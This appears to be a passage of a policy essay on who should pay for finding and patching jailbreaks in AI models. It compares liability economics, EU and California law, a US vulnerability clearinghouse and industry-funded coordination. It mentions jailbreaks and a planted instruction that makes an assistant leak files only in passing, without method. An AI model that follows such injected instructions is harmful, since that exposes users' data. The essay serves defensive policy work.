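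In *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, Lam (2015) also argues against full liability. In Lam's model, a vendor that pays for all damage invests too little in deterring attacks and too much in limiting the damage afterwards. A minimum standard combined with partial liability can correct this. An AI provider might make the equivalent mistake by relying on quick patches for known jailbreaks and doing too little to make new ones hard to find.

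*Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (Biczók, Romanosky and Liu, 2025) is more favourable to liability. It argues that vendors rush poor software to market largely because consumers bear most of the harm it causes. That is a good reason to make vendors pay, but it doesn't settle whether they should pay for damage or for the cost of updating.

### A provider with one wrapped customer and one self-hosted derivative

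Suppose a provider has two deployers. A tutoring site calls its hosted model, and a legal-research company has fine-tuned an open-weight version and runs it on its own servers.

The tutoring site gets classifier fixes automatically, so its main costs are testing and refusals. A version of patch liability could give the site a credit when a new classifier refuses more harmless requests than the provider promised, which would give the provider a financial reason to make the filter more precise. For new weights, the provider could charge customers less if they patch promptly, as August suggests, because it can see the model ID in each request.

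Under August and Tunca's conditions, the best policy may also depend on the model. If attackers can easily find new jailbreaks, they will often have one before the provider has a fix. Partial patch liability works best in that case, provided patching is cheap. A minimum standard could be better for a model like Claude Fable 5, for which Timm and colleagues' search found no universal jailbreak.

The legal-research company is much harder to help. Patching is expensive because the company has to retrain its model and test it again. If new jailbreaks are also easy to find, neither kind of liability works in August and Tunca's model. A developer that gives its weights away can't raise its price to cover liability, so if it were liable for every derivative's losses, its only protection would be to stop publishing weights. The developer also can't offer a discount for updating, because it can't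 see what the company runs.

Sharing costs in kind might be more practical. The developer could publish a notice explaining the risk and privately give deployers a test suite and training examples. It would have to prepare this package only once, and popular base models can have hundreds of derivatives, so the cost per derivative could be small. Deployers would still have to pay for their own computing and staff time, and no experiment has yet shown how well a repair made with such a package removes a particular jailbreak from a derivative.

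### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Of the laws considered here, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has the most detailed duties to report and fix flaws. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that companies supply commercially in the EU.

The reporting rules took effect on September 11, 2026, and Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that they also cover older products. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

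Most other duties start on December 11, 2027. From then on, a company that finds a flaw in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, which means a deployer must report to a provider. The company must also fix the flaw in its own product and share any code it wrote to do so. A manufacturer must also send users a notice with its security updates and publish information about the flaws it has fixed, whether or not attackers are exploiting them.

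Manufacturers will also have to handle flaws for at least five years, or for as long as they expect people to use the product if that is shorter. Security updates must normally be free. A device maker that builds in a hosted language model might have to replace it several times during the support period. Anthropic's platforms, for example, dropped Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months.

A jailbreak arguably counts as a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited by a cyber threat", and EU law defines cyber threats broadly enough to include harm to people who don't use the system. But the 24-hour reporting deadline applies only if a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system "without permission of the system owner". Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from a paid account has permission to use it, though not in that way.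 A planted instruction that makes an assistant leak another person's files fits this condition much better.

Whether these rules apply also depends on how the model is deployed. A provider's phone app needs the hosted model to work, so the model counts as part of the product. An ordinary website doesn't count as a product, and neither does a cloud service that someone else designed. The rules therefore probably don't apply to the tutoring company if it offers only a website. If it sells a downloadable app, it is the app's manufacturer, even though another company runs the model.

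The European Commission published guidance on such cases in July 2026. According to Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the guidance distinguishes cloud processing that is part of a product from outside services on which the manufacturer must do due diligence. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that a manufacturer's internal systems, including those that distribute security updates, don't count as part of the product. A classifier that screens an app's traffic could therefore be covered while the system that delivers its updates is not.

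For derivatives, the law puts most of the cost on the deployer. If the legal-research company sells software containing the fine-tuned model, it is responsible for the whole product, including the base model. The base model's developer has no manufacturer's duties if it releases the model as free and open-source software and makes no money from it. Some open-weight licences restrict use, so models released under them may not qualify for this exemption. Hosting the files does not by itself give a repository any duties.

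### The EU AI Act and product liability

The EU AI Act covers jailbreaks more directly, but treats them as a risk to manage rather than as individual flaws to report. Since August 2, 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on their models up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. Providers of the most capable models must also test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act's recitals mention the "circumvention of safety measures", and the voluntary code of practice for these providers mentions jailbreaking by name. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

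These rules still leave deployers without a clear right to a warning. A provider could describe jailbreaks in general terms in its documentation and never mention a particular one. A researcher's report of a working jailbreak isn't a serious incident, because a serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death or major disruption to infrastructure.

Most companies that fine-tune a model don't take on a model provider's duties. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat such a company as a provider only if its training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A separate rule requires makers of high-risk AI systems to have written agreements with their suppliers, and these agreements could cover jailbreak notices. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it.

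Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, manufacturers must compensate victims for damage from a defective product even if they were not at fault, and software counts as a product. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, so no court has used it yet. According to the Cyber Resilience Act, a lack of security updates could trigger this liability. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so a victim might be able to sue both a deployer and its provider.

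A jailbreak alone doesn't breach the directive. An injured person would have to show that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that this caused the injury. Proving causation would be difficult if the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. But the directive also covers people who aren't customers, so it could make companies pay for some of the harm to outsiders that the economic models leave out. It excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

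### California's SB 53 and the federal clearinghouse

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Developers would have to report a jailbreak that led to such harm, but not one that a researcher reported to them before any harm occurred.

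SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that promised in its framework to fix severe jailbreaks within a week could face a penalty if it took longer. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. The law doesn't require developers to warn deployers about a jailbreak.

The US executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a clearinghouse meant to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, check them, and help distribute patches. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives nobody a right to sue if the government fails to carry it out.

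The government launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. According to the White House (2026), it runs on "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", so taxpayers fund it without a new charge on AI companies. Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle sends its findings to vendors through VINCE, the CERT/CC platform that can also receive jailbreak reports from FLARE-AI.

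Gold Eagle mainly handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, not flaws in AI models. Its staff could probably use the same contacts and platform for jailbreaks, but they would need different tests and a list of model deployers. Anthropic's promise to notify the government of significant jailbreaks is separate from its promise to join the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, so other companies could join without sharing any jailbreaks.

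| Law or order | In effect | Does it cover a jailbreak? | Must anyone warn deployers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | September 11, 2026 | Unclear, and only if attackers are exploiting it | Yes, if they are affected users of a covered product |
| Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | December 11, 2027 | Unclear | Manufacturers must send notices with security updates |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | As a risk to reduce | Only through general documentation |
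| Product Liability Directive | For products after December 9, 2026 | Only if a defect causes damage | No |
| SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Only if it leads to a critical safety incident | No |
| Executive order of June 2026 | June 2, 2026 | Not mentioned | No, participation is voluntary |

### Liability as a reason to ignore reports

Making companies liable could discourage them from reading jailbreak reports, because a negligence claim often depends on what the company knew or should have known. A company that opens a report, rates it as severe and takes two months to fix the jailbreak has created evidence that could be used against it.

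Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, as evidence that companies worry about liability. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in April 2026 but withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic lobbied against it. OpenAI's initial support shows that at least one provider cared about liability, but not that any provider has ignored a jailbreak report because of liability concerns.

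The argument that liability encourages companies to avoid learning about or recording jailbreaks is strongest against negligence rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for damage from a defect whether or not it knew about the jailbreak, so ignorance protects it less, and a quick fix reduces the number of people it might have to pay. The EU's directive is closer to this approach. Companies would still have some reason to avoid records, because a report could help a victim prove that a defect existed.

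Reporting deadlines can create a similar problem. The EU's 24-hour period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploited flaw, so a company might delay investigating in order to claim it wasn't aware. A coordinator could make this harder by recording when it delivered each report and what evidence the report contained. Lawmakers could also reduce a company's liability if it acknowledges a report and releases a fix within a set time. The fix would have to pass an independent test, because otherwise a company could earn the reduction with a filter that blocks only the original prompt.

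### Voluntary sharing and a clearinghouse funded by AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 is the main voluntary arrangement between competing providers. It covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. Each company pays to prepare what it shares and to act on what it receives. A provider that already has a well-tested example of a jailbreak can pass it to competitors cheaply, and they may share their own findings in return.

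Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to share jailbreak data and fixes routinely, as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. They also want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement. But most deployers don't belong to the Forum, so a provider's competitor could learn about a jailbreak and fix its own model while thousands of products that use the provider's weights stay exposed.

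Companies may also worry that sharing information with competitors breaks antitrust law. Wiley notes that a 2015 US law gives companies antitrust and liability protection when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it. Even if renewed, it might not protect companies that share information about a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon without harming any computer.

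For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, grade the reports on one scale, and notify every affected AI company and relevant government body at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to fix the problem and could use shared datasets to train their classifiers. The people who reported the jailbreaks could then publish their work with credit and receive a bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

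Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that participating AI companies fund the bounties, but they don't say who would pay for the staff, secure storage and expert reviewers. They also don't list deployers among those the clearinghouse would notify, so someone else would have to do much of the downstream work.

Voluntary funding gives each company a reason to let the others pay. Suppose a clearinghouse costs $6 million a year and is worth $3 million to each of four providers. If all four split the cost equally, each gains $1.5 million. If three providers would pay anyway, the fourth gains $3 million by contributing nothing and still receiving the warnings. The clearinghouse could warn only members, but then the fourth provider's users, and the public, would be less safe. Kannan and Telang found a similar problem with private companies that warn only their subscribers.

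The clearinghouse could divide its costs by charging companies for each confirmed jailbreak. The companies that cause the most work would then pay the most, but they would have a reason to dispute reports and discourage outside testing. A fee based on revenue or usage would avoid this, but a company with a well-protected model would pay as much as a company of the same size with a weak one. Published fix times would still put some pressure on the weaker provider.

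Company funding could also influence the grading, since the clearinghouse would depend on the companies it rates. Fixed contributions for several years would help, because a company couldn't withdraw its money after one embarrassing result. A board that the contributors don't control would also help.

### The case for charging each group

Providers are the natural first choice to pay for fixes because they control the classifiers and the original weights and can spread the cost over many customers. Making them pay for the refusals and retesting that a fix causes would also give them a reason to consider these costs when they design it. However, a rule that charges only commercial providers would miss many developers that release open weights for free, and charging those developers too could lead them to stop publishing. A duty to send out a notice and a basic test would cost them much less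 than liability for every derivative.

**Deployers** profit from their products and are the only ones who can retrain a derivative they run themselves. They also know which refusals would hurt their customers. But they often don't know about a jailbreak and can't easily tell whether their model has it. Charging them before anyone has a duty to warn them would punish small companies for flaws they couldn't have found. Even after a warning, many would have little reason to act if outsiders suffer most of the harm.

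**Model hosts** include cloud companies that run models and repositories that distribute them. There are few of them, and each reaches many deployers. A few hosting companies accounted for much of the progress in patching OpenSSL, and a repository could attach a warning to every affected model's page at little cost. But a repository can't update downloaded copies, and if it had to pay for flaws in them, developers might move their models to a site outside the law's reach. A cloud company that runs the model has much more control, so it is more reasonable to make it pay for updates.

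The public has a strong reason to fund coordination, because many potential victims neither buy from the provider nor use the product. A publicly funded coordinator that pays finders had the lowest total cost of the four options in Kannan and Telang's model. It could also warn small deployers that would never join an industry group. But if taxpayers pay for the whole response, providers have less reason to prevent jailbreaks. The government may also have its own interest in a dispute, as it did when it restricted Fable 5. Public money would therefore be better spent on an independent coordinator that checks reports, warns deployers and publishes fix times, while providers pay for the fixes.
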